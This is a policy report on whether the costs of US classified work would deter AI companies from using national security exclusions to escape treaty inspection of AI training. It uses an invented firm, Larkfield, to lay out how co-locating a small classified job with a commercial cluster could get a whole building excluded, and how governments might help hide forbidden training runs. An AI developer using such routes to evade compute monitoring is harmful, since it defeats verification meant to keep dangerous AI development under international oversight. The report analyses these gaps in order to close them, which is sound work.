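# Would the burdens of classified work stop AI companies from using secrecy to escape treaty inspection?

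## The inspection exemption and the argument that secrecy is too costly to abuse

Treaties on dangerous technologies often let inspectors visit sites to check that governments are keeping their promises. Governments that accept such visits tend to want an exception for their own military and intelligence work. This exception, called a national security exclusion, lets a state keep inspectors away from certain places, activities or information. If states ever agree to limit or monitor advanced AI, they will probably ask for one. An AI company could then game the exclusion by bringing its work under government secrecy mainly to keep inspectors out, or by expanding the secret part of its business for the same reason.

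One answer to this worry is that few companies would take on the burdens of classified work just to avoid an inspector. A US company that handles classified information, meaning information the government has formally ruled must stay secret for national security, has to staff that work with people the government has vetted and keep foreign employees largely away from it. The company must also accept limits on what it publishes and sells, and open its premises to government reviewers.

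No AI inspection treaty is in force, so nobody has seen how companies behave under one. Diplomacy has not gone beyond appeals. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most capable AI models and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

### What inspectors would look at

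Researchers have nonetheless worked out the inspections in some detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) categorizes the measures from eight proposals. One of the fullest texts is a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. They concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

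The draft treaty would require any chip cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, to be kept in a declared data center. Each state would give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors, cameras and power meters could then track what the chips do.

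The draft regulates training runs, the long computations that produce a model, by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, they use. A run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its training code, its training data and an estimate of the total computation. It could not start until on-site American and Chinese inspectors had approved the run in writing. The draft also allows for auditors embedded in high-risk organizations, including former AI labs, and for interviews with researchers.

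Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, leave open which rules states would choose and ask what inspectors would have to establish under any of them. They list four things:

- developers produced their declared models and outputs in the way they claim;
- those models, and the data and code behind them, have the required properties, for example on tests of whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain;
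- the operators of known data centers can account for all the computing done there;
- nobody is running a hidden data center.

Excluding data centers from inspection would do the most damage to the accounting of how chips are used. If inspectors cannot see into one large data center, they cannot rule out that its chips were used for a forbidden run.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines a milder agreement between the United States and China. Developers could keep training large models but would have to declare in advance any run above a set size and accept monitoring of it. Labs and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records, a joint secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories, and inspectors would request access when the evidence suggested a breach.

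The two designs would give a company very different reasons to hide. The first treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the roughly 3×10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, so a developer that escaped the treaty could keep building frontier models while its rivals had to stop. Under Daley's bargain, a company that escaped would gain only confidentiality and less paperwork, unless it meant to break the declaration rule.

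In-person visits would probably be the smaller part of either regime. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, who studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, also give visits a secondary role in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. They would rely first on continuous data about electricity, chip exports and cloud use, and send people when something looks unusual, when a state asks, or on routine visits to the largest sites. An exemption that stopped the visits but not the data collection would therefore do little to help a company hide something.

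### Why states would want an exclusion

An inspector who comes to count chips may also learn sensitive information about national security. Daley points out that one cluster can serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs. Someone checking a training run there could learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings support national security work.

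The strength of this concern depends on what the inspector sees. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think it very unlikely that a person walking through a data center would pick up highly sensitive information. The visitor sees the layout, hardware and cabling, which the visit is meant to check. The locations of AI chips are more sensitive, since an army that depends on them will not want a rival to know where they all are. Training code, data and usage logs can reveal still more. The good-faith case for an exclusion is therefore stronger for records than for server halls.

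US nuclear law already contains an exclusion of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and its Additional Protocol with the United States lets the US government unilaterally exclude activities of "direct national security significance" and the associated locations and information. *National security exclusion*, a clause in the Defense Department's contracting rules, requires a contractor that must report an activity under the protocol to notify the department's program manager. The manager then either assesses whether and how the IAEA could have access or writes a justification for keeping it out. Congress put the exclusion into statute in 2006. The text, in GovInfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, bars inspection of any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance, and does not permit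 disclosure of classified information to the IAEA.

Two details affect how easily a company could abuse the exemption. The contractor only triggers the decision, and officials make it. The test for a site is its significance to national security, so the presence of classified material supports exclusion but doesn't guarantee it. The manager may conclude that inspectors can enter by a route that avoids the secrets.

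An AI treaty might well allow a narrower exemption than the United States has under its IAEA agreement. The United States accepted IAEA inspection voluntarily, as a recognized nuclear-weapon state whose arsenal was already known. American and Chinese developers would be the main object of an AI treaty, and neither government has much reason to grant the other such a wide exemption. Harack and colleagues suggest that a treaty could at first exempt a small, capped number of each state's sites or computing jobs, perhaps lowering the cap over time. Scher and colleagues offer no full exemption. Under their proposal, sensitive data centers would get more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners, but the treaty body would still have to satisfy itself that no dangerous AI work took place there.

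The draft treaty does leave a political way to avoid inspection. Challenge inspections, which give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, need the consensus of a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block one on its own territory. A near-identical draft article on the website If Anyone Builds It requires only a majority.

### How a company could misuse it

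Larkfield, an invented American company, trains large general-purpose models in two data centers, sells access to them in forty countries and employs many engineers who are not US citizens. It might want to avoid inspection because it plans a forbidden training run, or it might plan nothing illegal and simply not want to show its training code to people who could take the ideas to a competitor.

Companies have acted on that milder motive before. In the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Harack and colleagues expect AI companies to adapt to inspection rules as well, and point to Nvidia, which designed new chips for the Chinese market after the US government restricted its sales there. In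 neither case did a company seek government secrecy to get around the rules, so these cases support the claim about motive but are not evidence that companies would use secrecy this way.

A company would probably abuse the exemption by putting classified and commercial work in the same building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises states to keep AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, because inspections there could leak secrets, and Harack and colleagues give the same advice. Larkfield could instead win a modest contract to process intelligence data and install that work in the same building as its largest commercial cluster. It could then tell officials, truthfully, that anyone reading the building's power and network logs would learn something about the intelligence work. If the officials excluded the building from inspection,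 inspectors could no longer monitor the commercial training inside it either. Larkfield would not have had to lie, so this abuse would be hard to tell from ordinary caution.

### Four things called "classified status"

US officials classify information by the harm they expect from its disclosure: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. A company cannot classify its own research on its own authority. Nuclear weapons data are an exception. As Scher and colleagues explain, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made such data classified by default, so private researchers can create classified information without any official ruling on it. No such rule covers AI in general.

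"Classified status" can mean four different things, and the argument about burdens goes wrong if we confuse them. Larkfield could acquire all four, perhaps over several years.

Larkfield could first become a cleared company by getting a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that the company may have access to classified information. The clearance doesn't make anything Larkfield owns secret, and its engineers carry on as before.

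Larkfield might next sign a classified contract, one that it cannot perform without access to classified information, to help the Defense Department plan supply routes. The secrecy rules cover the people and material involved in that job, and Larkfield's other customers may never notice.

To do the job on its own premises, Larkfield would need a cleared site, which is a place the government has approved for classified work. The site could be one locked room in one of its two data centers, and clearing that room would not make everything else in the building classified.

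Finally, a model or dataset could itself be classified. Larkfield further trains a copy of its commercial model on intelligence reports, and the government classifies the copy, while the original remains an ordinary product.

Some of these would help Larkfield against inspectors much more than others. A clearance without any secret work gives officials no grounds to exclude anything. The contract gives them a reason to protect the work done under it. The classified model gives them a reason to withhold that model's files, though inspectors could still count the chips and measure the power they use. Larkfield would gain most if officials excluded a whole building because it contained the cleared room, since inspectors then couldn't examine any of the computing done there.

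### The deterrence argument

The claim that secrecy costs too much to abuse has no standard statement in the literature on AI verification, and no known study tests it directly. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs like this:

1. Classified status brings heavy burdens.
2. The burdens fall on the company that seeks it.
3. The burdens exceed what the company gains by avoiding inspection.
4. So few companies will seek classified status for that reason alone.

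Premise 1 mostly concerns documented facts. Four sections of this report check it against the rules and any available figures. They cover cleared staff, foreign employees and users, publishing and selling, and government control over sites, systems and owners.

Premise 2 could fail in two ways. A government that also wants to keep a company's work from foreign inspectors might lighten the burdens or pay for them. Or the company might confine the burdens to a classified enclave (a separate room, network or data center) and run the rest of its business as usual. The section on who grants classified status covers the first case, and the section on how AI companies keep classified work separate covers the second.

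Premise 3 compares the burdens of classified work with the gain from escaping inspection, and nobody has measured either for an AI company. The gain depends heavily on the treaty, because escaping a ban on frontier training is worth far more than escaping a duty to declare it. The section on when the burdens outweigh the gain covers this comparison in detail.

The step from the premises to the conclusion also needs care, because of the words "for that reason alone". Suppose Larkfield already has a clearance, a defense contract and a locked room, all for honest commercial reasons. It has already taken on most of the burdens of starting classified work, so it now weighs only the added burden of moving one more project into that room. Premises 1 to 3 could all be true of newcomers and still reveal little about Larkfield.

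## Who grants classified status, and when a government might help a company hide

In the US, government officials, not companies, decide what counts as classified, which companies may handle it and whether to keep treaty inspectors away from a site. A company acting alone would have to persuade or mislead several of these officials before it could hide anything. Hiding would be much easier if the officials also wanted to keep the inspectors out.

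### Who may classify information

The rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Barack Obama signed. They still applied in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the government's handling of secrets, cited the order as their source in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*. An official can classify something for the first time only if four conditions all hold:

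- The official has classification authority. The President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials whom the President designates have it, and they can delegate it in writing to other government officials. Nobody can delegate it to a company executive.
- The government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had someone else produce it.
- The information belongs to one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence methods, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
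- The official concludes that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Commercial AI stays outside the system mainly because the government must have an interest in information before it can be classified. Larkfield pays for its main model, trains it on its own chips and sells access to it around the world. No official could mark that model Secret under the order, however dangerous its abilities, because the government does not own or control it and did not commission it. The copy trained on intelligence reports meets this requirement because Larkfield produces it for the government. A contract that let an agency decide who may use the main model might arguably give the government enough control to meet it too.

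Larkfield can still start the classification process. A contractor that produces something it believes needs classification must protect the material as the order prescribes and send it to the agency with authority over the subject, which has 30 days to decide. Suppose Larkfield, already a contractor, reports that a new training method could help foreign armies. For up to a month it would have an official reason not to show the method to inspectors, even if the agency eventually decided not to classify it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would get inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours, so a month's delay could defeat the purpose of the visit. A treaty could close this gap by refusing to recognize secrecy that an official has not yet approved.

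Contractors' employees also mark documents as classified, though they have no classification authority. Once an official has ruled on a subject, the agency writes a classification guide that lists which details are secret and at what level, and the contractor applies the guide to whatever it produces. A loosely written guide gives the company a lot of discretion. For ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), inspectors examined nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and found fault with eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the person using them. Nine guides are too few to represent the whole government, but this fault would help a company that wanted to read its guide broadly.

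An official may also classify a collection of facts that are harmless individually if together they reveal something that meets the standard for secrecy. Larkfield's power readings, cabling plans and job schedules might each be unremarkable but together show when an intelligence agency is busy. This gives some legal support to Larkfield's truthful complaint about the building where it does both kinds of work. The government would still need to show that it has an interest in records that a private company keeps about its own premises.

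The order does forbid officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. It also forbids them from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. If an AI treaty had the force of US law, classifying a training run to hide that it broke the treaty would clearly violate these rules. The rules less clearly cover Larkfield's milder motive, keeping its code from competitors, because guarding a trade secret does not stop anyone else from competing.

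All of this depends on the official's purpose, which is hard to prove. An official who sincerely believes that disclosure would hurt national security can classify the work even if Larkfield suggested it for another reason. People with authorized access can challenge a classification before an impartial official or panel and then appeal to an interagency panel, and agencies must protect them from retribution. This route is open to a cleared Larkfield engineer but not to a foreign inspector. Outside checks are also sparse. ISOO made five on-site inspections of agencies in fiscal 2024.

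*It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, a September 2026 article from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, accuses both Democratic and Republican administrations of exploiting overclassification. Its complaint is about agencies escaping public scrutiny rather than companies escaping inspectors, but it does suggest that the written bans have not stopped officials who found secrecy convenient. Classification can also last much longer than an AI model stays near the frontier, which is rarely even two years. An official who cannot settle on an earlier date marks the information for declassification after ten years, or up to 25 if it is sensitive enough.

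### How a company gets a facility clearance

Before anyone at Larkfield can see classified information, the company needs a facility clearance. The procedure is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the US rulebook for contractors that handle such information. For most of them the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes the decision. Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide for employers, adds the practical deadlines. The steps are these, though the middle ones overlap:

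1. A sponsor asks DCSA to start. The company cannot apply for itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to request the clearance because the company needs classified information for a legitimate government purpose.
2. The company submits its forms and governance documents within 20 days of DCSA's welcome email. DCSA wants to see who ultimately owns the company, who runs it and what foreign interests it has.
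3. The government vets the key managers. The senior manager, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must each get a personnel clearance, which is a decision that a named person may have access to classified information. DCSA decides which other executives and directors need one. The company must send in the investigation requests and fingerprints by day 45.
4. DCSA reviews foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), meaning the foreign ties that it must judge harmless or offset before it can clear the company.
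5. DCSA decides. It can issue an interim clearance, at its sole discretion, while the full investigations continue.

Larkfield would still need a separate approval before it could keep classified material in its locked room.

For a company that only wants to avoid inspectors, finding a sponsor is probably the hardest part. According to Jones, requests often fail because they do not clearly show a genuine need for classified access. The *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, found that contracting agencies are often unwilling to sponsor companies or do not understand how to.

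If government agencies are reluctant to sponsor Larkfield, a private company can do it instead. A cleared defense contractor that wants to build Larkfield's models into a classified product has a commercial reason to bring Larkfield in as a subcontractor. The need for access must still be real, but a leading AI developer would have little trouble finding real classified work, and the sponsor would not have to know why Larkfield wanted it so much.

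DCSA publishes no average time for the whole process and tells companies it cannot give a timeline. Figures for parts of the process suggest that a new company would wait most of a year. A Top Secret personnel clearance takes 243 days on average, according to the news site ClearanceJobs, and key managers at a company seeking that level go through the same kind of vetting. MITRE found that the review of a company's foreign ties, including the measures to offset them, commonly takes 40 weeks or more. The two waits can run at the same time, and an interim clearance can shorten them.

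Bad paperwork lengthens the process. Jones, citing DCSA's December 2025 newsletter, reports that the agency handles about 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them because something is missing or incomplete. DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and FCL Package Submission Procedures* (2023) put the rejection rate for sponsorship packages at 53%, but returns and rejections are different, so the two rates do not show that the problem got worse. The queue shrank to 247 pending cases in fiscal 2025, from more than 300 in each of the two other years Jones gives, and DCSA issued 1,132 clearances.

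MITRE collected its evidence from 105 organizations. Most were contractors or bodies that represent or serve them, and these have an interest in lighter rules, so some of their complaints may be exaggerated. But the personnel figures come from DCSA, and they also show waits of many months.

Such delays would stop a company that reacts late. If Larkfield learns in March that inspectors are coming in May, it cannot get cleared in time through the ordinary process. The delays would not stop a company that plans a year ahead or is already cleared.

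Keeping a clearance is easier than getting one. DCSA can end it when the company no longer needs access, so Larkfield could not keep an unused clearance indefinitely, but a steady supply of small classified jobs would preserve it. DCSA can also invalidate a clearance, which bars the company from new classified contracts, or revoke it if the company cannot or will not protect the information. Jones cites budget figures showing 24 invalidations and no revocations in fiscal 2025. DCSA would have no obvious reason to act against a company that followed the security rules while abusing the inspection exemption, because it reviews how contractors protect secrets and does not review whether the information should be secret.

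### Who asks for an exclusion

A facility clearance does not entitle a company to turn inspectors away, because someone has to invoke the treaty's exclusion. Under the Defense Department's rule on nuclear inspections (*National security exclusion*, as it read in 2024), the contractor only notifies the program manager. The program manager then assesses whether inspectors can have access or sends the responsible treaty office a justification for keeping them out. Officials must consider former activities as well as current ones, so a location might qualify for exclusion because of past work.

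If the United States copied this procedure for AI, Larkfield could not declare itself exempt. A company with no defense program would have no program manager to notify, so Larkfield would need a defense contract first. Once it had one, it would supply most of the facts. The manager would know what the Defense Department bought, but would rely on Larkfield to explain how far that work shares power, cooling and networks with the commercial training next door. Larkfield could describe the two as inseparable, and the manager would need independent engineers, and a reason to send them, to find out whether that was true.

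The manager may not have a reason to arrange partial access. Program managers have to deliver a program, and an inspection brings them risk and delay with no obvious benefit. It takes work to shield equipment or plan a particular route through the building, so some managers might prefer to write a justification for keeping inspectors out, even with no wish to help Larkfield cheat. This is an inference from the design of the rule, not from any record of how managers have used it. A government could guard against needless exclusion by giving the decision to an official with no stake in the program and allowing exclusion only where partial access had proved impossible.

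### When the government wants to hide the site too

Suppose the Defense Department relies on Larkfield's models, suspects that China is breaking the treaty, and wants Larkfield to go ahead with a training run above the legal limit. The officials who were supposed to stop Larkfield would then have a strong reason to help it.

A government that wanted to help a company hide could start by sponsoring its clearance. A company needs a legitimate government purpose to be cleared, and an agency can create one by writing a classified contract. If the ordinary process is too slow, DCSA can grant an interim clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an agency can also request a limited clearance for a single narrow contract if it describes a compelling need and formally accepts the risk. The company must still meet the other requirements, including the one on foreign ties, but the government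 also decides whether it has met them.

The government can also speed up vetting when it wants to. MITRE found that delays and obstacles mostly came from how agencies interpreted and carried out the rules, and rarely from gaps in law or basic policy, so an administration could remove many of them without asking Congress. In June, DCSA (2026) published a plan that aims to finish vetting for facility clearances and foreign ties within 14 days of receiving a package in 90% of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. The plan allows an average of 45 more days to put measures against foreign influence in place.

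DCSA may miss these targets. The plan depends on a new computer system that the agency wants fully working by the end of fiscal 2027, but Jones, citing the Government Accountability Office, reports that the facility-clearance part is not due until fiscal 2028. The reform is also meant for all contractors, not favored ones. If it works, though, it will remove much of the delay that now makes a clearance unattractive to a company with dubious motives.

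Officials could help Larkfield most by making the designation broad. They could draft a classification guide that covers Larkfield's training code as well as the intelligence data, or ask the treaty office to exclude the whole building when excluding one locked room would be enough. Neither step would burden Larkfield much. Its commercial engineers might even keep their usual access to the building, because excluding a building from inspection need not make everything inside it classified.

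Two White House documents from June 2026 have already brought officials and AI developers closer together. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to secure their most advanced AI. Agencies may help companies vet staff and improve the physical and cyber security of data centers, and may offer technical support like that given to defense contractors. The memorandum also orders a plan for advanced AI computing facilities with high security requirements. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI.

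Both documents have ordinary purposes, such as preventing theft and getting good models to the armed forces, and neither is about treaty inspections. But they weaken the deterrence argument in two ways. The government would take over some of the work of security and perhaps some of the cost. More AI developers would also have a legitimate need for clearances, for instance to discuss classified test results, and could later use those clearances as a starting point for hiding work from inspectors.

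So the burdens of classified work cannot restrain a government that wants to hide something, because Larkfield bears them while the government makes the decisions. Officials can hurry the vetting and pay for the secure data center, and contracts already let companies recover many security costs. Premise 2 of the deterrence argument, that the burdens fall on the company that seeks classified status, is therefore only partly true. Some burdens still fall on the company because they are hard to lift without giving up the secrecy. An agency could compensate Larkfield for a model it is barred from selling, but it could not easily let Larkfield's foreign engineers work on that model.

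A deliberate plot between a company and its government is the extreme case and probably not the most common one. An official might know nothing of a forbidden training run and just want to keep foreigners away from a supplier. Larkfield would ask for a broad exclusion, the official would see no harm in it, and nobody would investigate further. A treaty that punished only knowing collusion would not cover this case.

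No US agency is publicly known to have given a company classified status to help it escape treaty inspectors. That is weak evidence that none would, because a successful case would stay secret and most arms control treaties have had little to do with companies like Larkfield.

The treaty itself might restrain the government. American officials who excluded a commercial data center would have to expect China to exclude one of its own, and would have to weigh the damage if the hidden run came to light. The cap on exempt sites that Harack and colleagues suggest would give the government a more selfish reason to refuse. If the United States could exempt only five sites, giving one to Larkfield would leave four for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. US secrecy law would add less restraint, because a President can replace the executive order that bans abuse.

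### China's secrecy qualification

Chinese AI companies would face the same temptation under different rules. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, requires companies that develop or produce weapons involving state secrets to pass a government review and obtain a secrecy qualification. Under accreditation measures from 2016, the state secrecy authorities grant this qualification together with the defense industry regulator and the military's equipment department. Unlike an American company, a Chinese company can apply on its own behalf, but it must have secret military work or the prospect of it.

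China's limits on foreign ties are stricter on paper than the American ones. The 2016 measures exclude companies with foreign controlling shareholders or direct foreign investment, and cap indirect foreign holdings at 20%. They count investors from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as foreign. Senior managers and the staff who do the secret work must be Chinese citizens. DCSA judges foreign ownership case by case and can accept measures that offset it. A Chinese AI developer with foreign venture capital might have to restructure to qualify, or put the military work in a separate company with only domestic owners.

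It is harder to establish whether Beijing would soften these limits for a company it wanted to hide. The authorities that grant the qualification also write the rules, and they have relaxed them before. The 2008 version generally excluded foreign investment, while the 2016 version allows foreign investors to hold a minority stake indirectly. Beijing may have changed the details again since. Little can be learned from the published rules about how officials treat individual applicants, and there is no known public record of a waiver for an AI company. A Chinese company with few foreign owners or employees might also need a waiver less than Larkfield would. The strict limits on foreign ties would hardly burden such a company, so they would do little to discourage it from seeking the qualification to avoid inspection.

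## Cleared staff: delays, numbers and money

A facility clearance lets Larkfield take on secret work, but every employee who will see classified information also needs a personnel clearance. The burden depends mostly on how many employees need one, and a company that only wants to keep inspectors out might need very few.

### Who needs a clearance

Employees need a clearance if they see classified information, whatever their job title. At Larkfield, the engineers who train a copy of the company's model on intelligence reports would need clearances, as would the people who run their computers and the key managers whom the government vets anyway. The engineers who train the commercial model would not need them.

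If officials classified the commercial model itself, Larkfield would have to clear everyone who worked on it, perhaps hundreds of people, and remove from the project anyone who couldn't get a clearance. But if Larkfield only wanted a locked room that gave officials a reason to exclude the whole building from inspection, it could clear just a dozen people.

Contractors must limit clearance requests to the minimum number of people they need and may not build up a "cache of cleared employees", according to the NISPOM rule quoted in Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, another July 2026 guide for employers. Larkfield would therefore struggle to clear its whole research staff now in case inspectors came later. The rule does little to stop the locked-room plan, which needs few clearances.

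Vetting has three phases. In initiation, the employee fills in a questionnaire and gives fingerprints, and the employer or agency sends the application to investigators. DCSA usually does the investigation. It handles about 95% of the federal government's background checks, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit. In adjudication, officials weigh the findings and decide whether the person may have access.

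Officials refuse few applicants for security clearances. The head of the Defense Department's hearings office put the share of favorable outcomes at 98%, according to the March minutes of NISPPAC (2026), the committee where officials and contractors discuss the secrecy rules. But that figure covers only people whom employers chose to put forward, so an AI lab whose researchers have close family abroad might see more refusals.

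Some employees can start classified work before the final decision on their clearance. The NISPOM allows temporary eligibility, usually called an interim clearance, for US citizens with no adverse information on record. It lasts up to a year unless DCSA extends it, and DCSA can withdraw it without appeal. Jones found no published figure for how long it takes to get an interim clearance. Many contracts don't accept interim clearances, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Security Clearance* (2024).

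The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs vetting reform, estimates in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) that about 80% of workers can start before their vetting ends. But that estimate mixes federal employees with contractors, and only about half of agencies had recently supplied data. It also covers a different decision from the interim clearance that Larkfield's engineers would need.

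Vetting continues after an employee gets a clearance. DCSA stopped taking requests for periodic reinvestigations in June 2026 and now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated record checks alert officials to possible problems. Nearly a million contractor employees are enrolled, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). Companies must also report adverse information about their cleared staff and any signs of an insider threat.

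Alerts can also cause delays. LaToya Coleman of the defense contractor MANTECH told the committee in September that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new programs. The number of alerts waiting for a follow-up investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

The Performance Accountability Council's main report, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting. An AI engineer with several other job offers could easily do the same, so Larkfield might have to pay extra or hire its second choice.

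### How long it takes

ClearanceJobs breaks the 243-day average for a contractor's Top Secret clearance down by phase and does the same for Secret. Its article has no date, but it reports what Tom Giancoli of DCSA presented at the committee's latest meeting, which Jamison's account places on September 2, 2026. The figures are averages over all initial cases:

| Phase | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
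| Initiation | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

Adjudication is now the longest phase at both levels. In March, a DCSA adviser told NISPPAC that the agency had completed so many investigations that cases were piling up at adjudication. The backlog was then about 12,000 cases, three-quarters of them at the Secret level.

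The government-wide averages look much better. For the second quarter of fiscal 2026, the Performance Accountability Council reports 148 days for high-risk positions, including those with Top Secret access, and 85 days for moderate-risk positions, including those with Secret access.

One reason is that the government-wide figures combine contractors with civil servants and a very large number of military recruits (ClearanceJobs, *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process*, 2026). Recruits are mostly young and probably have less history to check.

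The other reason is that the new contractor figures include the slowest tenth of cases, which the government-wide figures leave out. For high-risk investigations, including the slowest tenth raised the third-quarter average from 67 days to 82.

We can separate the two effects for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, when both sets of figures left out the slowest tenth. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors waited 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, while Jones gives government-wide averages of 205 and 92. So the mix of people accounted for 22 days at Top Secret and 64 at Secret. The rise in the contractors' Top Secret wait from 227 to 243 days does not show that vetting got slower, because DCSA changed its method in between.

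Older official figures are less reliable. The GAO auditors checked 42 statistics on waiting times and found 36 inaccurate. Most of the errors came from DCSA, which had been dropping the slowest cases both in each phase and overall, so the times published from 2020 to 2024 were too short. DCSA has since corrected the method. The auditors also found that the official count began only when the employee submitted the form, so it left out up to 15 days spent filling it in and fixing mistakes.

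For a company like Larkfield, eight months is a fair estimate of the wait for a new Top Secret clearance. The government wants to cut its own average waits to 75 days for high-risk positions and 40 days for moderate-risk ones. If contractors' waits fell that far, the delay would discourage almost no one.

Larkfield could also skip most of the wait by hiring people who already have clearances. The Defense Department takes about two days to accept someone the government has already vetted at the same level or higher. Jones, whose employer runs a job board for cleared workers, thinks this is often the best way to fill an urgent job.

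Few people are likely to have both a clearance and experience training frontier models, so this would not help much if officials classified Larkfield's main model. It would help a great deal with the locked-room plan, because the work in that room only has to be real classified work, which an ordinary cleared software engineer could do.

### Who pays

The government pays for the investigations, so Larkfield would not have to. Agencies reported spending just over $983 million on them in fiscal 2024, according to ISOO, but the figure is unreliable. The reported total was $1.5 billion in 2021 and about $300 million in 2023, and ISOO could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had changed how they counted it.

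Larkfield would have to pay its security staff, build and maintain the secure rooms, and cover the wages of people who cannot start work. A Defense Department official told NISPPAC that an Air Force pilot program had cut the time needed to give contractors' staff access to especially sensitive intelligence material by 60% to 80%, recovering about $100 million a year in billable work otherwise lost to idle time.

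That is a lot of money for one step of the process in one military department. But the companies losing it have employees with little else to do until they get access. Larkfield's engineers could keep working on the commercial model for all eight months, so the company would probably lose much less to idle time than a defense contractor does.

Companies can recover some of this money through their contracts. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs, which generally include the cost of meeting the government's security requirements. Under a fixed-price contract, the company must include its security costs in its bid and absorb any overrun. A newcomer will find it harder to recover what it spends before it wins a classified contract.

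No known public figure shows what share of their security costs contractors recover. The share matters for the deterrence argument because Larkfield needs a real classified contract to abuse the exemption, and that contract would help pay for the locked room.

### What a secure room costs

We found no reliable public price for a secure room or a classified data center, and any average would hide large differences. A room where a few people read Secret documents needs far less protection than a hall full of AI chips that process intelligence data.

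The delays are better documented. Contractors told NISPPAC that getting a facility accredited takes 12 to 18 months, longer than the average wait for a Top Secret clearance. They also complained about a tool the government is developing to assess the risk of electronic signals leaking out of a building. They said it tends to rate every case as high risk, which forces companies into expensive refits. The minutes include no cost figures for these refits.

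Some of these burdens are easing. Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas for classified material if they follow DCSA's procedures. Congress also created a pilot program that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's shared systems instead of building their own.

Shared systems would make honest classified work much cheaper without helping a company that wants to hide from inspectors. If Larkfield does its intelligence work in someone else's building, officials have no reason to keep inspectors out of Larkfield's own. To abuse the exemption, Larkfield would have to do the secret work next to its own chips, which means paying for the room and waiting for the accreditation. A treaty could make abuse harder by requiring companies to do small classified jobs at shared sites unless they can show why that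 won't work.

### What contractors spend on security

The best evidence on total cost is an official survey of contractors. In 2017, according to the Department of Defense's *Industry Cost Collection Report Survey*, the survey's population was the 3,888 cleared facilities approved to store classified material. Officials sorted them into five classes by the size, scope and complexity of their security programs. The class for the largest programs (AA) had 21 facilities, A had 75, B had 120, C had 297 and D had 3,375.

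Officials surveyed every facility in the top four classes and about a third of those in class D. They asked each facility's security officer how much the facility spent on security labor that year and what percentage of its total security cost that labor made up. Dividing the first answer by the second gives the total. If Larkfield spent $300,000 on security staff and its security officer thought this was 60% of its security costs, the estimated total would be $500,000.

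This spares companies a long search through their accounts for costs that, unlike labor, are hard to identify. The figure for those costs therefore depends on a security officer's estimate of a percentage. If the true share at Larkfield were 40%, the total would be $750,000.

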